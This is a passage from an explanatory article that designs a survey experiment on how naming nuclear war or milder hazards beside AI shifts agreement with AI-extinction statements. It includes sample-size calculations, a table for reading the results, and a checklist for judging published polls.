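The order of the three questions should vary at random, since Brewer and Chapman's results suggest that contrast may affect only the first answer.

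The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 59 percent agree with the short version, as Rethink Priorities found for the original, and that naming nuclear war lowers this to 54 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is:

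n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of agreement, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With 0.59 and 0.54, this becomes 7.85 × 0.4903 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,540 people per group. Smaller effects need far larger samples:

| Change in agreement | People per group | Total for five groups |
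|---|---|---|
| 59% to 49% | 390 | 1,950 |
| 59% to 54% | 1,540 | 7,700 |
| 59% to 56% | 4,260 | 21,300 |

These figures assume one comparison between two groups. Comparing each of the four hazards with the short sentence makes four comparisons, which increases the chance of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent threshold by four, which raises the sample needed to detect a five-point fall to about 2,190 people per group, or just under 11,000 across the five groups. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines were about as large in total, so a survey of this size is realistic.

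With 1,540 people per group, researchers could also detect a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations in a rating. If they looked only at the third of each group who answered a given question first, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be about 0.18.

| Result, compared with the short sentence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war lowers agreement but not the ratings of AI | People object to the comparison without becoming less worried |
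| Nuclear war raises the ratings and power cuts lower them | Assimilation |
| Nuclear war lowers the ratings and power cuts raise them | Contrast |
| Nuclear war raises severity and lowers probability | People use the comparison differently for each judgment |
| All four hazards change the answers by the same amount | People react to having any comparison, or to the longer sentence |

If mentioning power cuts makes the sentence sound absurd, some people might reject it for that reason, which would make the results harder to interpret. Researchers could run a small pilot to test several mild hazards and choose the one that sounds most natural. To compare the results with earlier polls, they would also need a sixth group to read the original sentence, which names both pandemics and nuclear war.

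### How to read a published poll

Until somebody runs such an experiment, readers have to judge each poll by its questionnaire, which is more useful than the headline. Five things are worth checking:

- The wording. Look for any disaster named beside AI, and check whether people judged how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it would be or how much priority it deserved. A "threat to humanity" may also mean something much milder than extinction.
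- The list. Count the hazards and how many of them people could choose. A low rank for AI may only mean that people feared something else more, and a hazard with several entries has an advantage when people divide up probabilities.
- The answer format. Words such as "unlikely" are especially vague. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers conveyed an analyst's meaning better than words did. NATO's scale, which they tested, uses "highly unlikely" for every chance below 10 percent, so it can't separate 5 percent from 1 in 30 million.
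- The order. See whether AI came before or after the other hazards, and whether the pollster shuffled them. Shuffling spreads the effect of order across the hazards, but doesn't stop one answer from influencing the next.
- The questions just before. A series on war, job losses or the end of the world may change what people have in mind when they reach AI. If the pollster publishes only the question about AI, readers can't rule this out.
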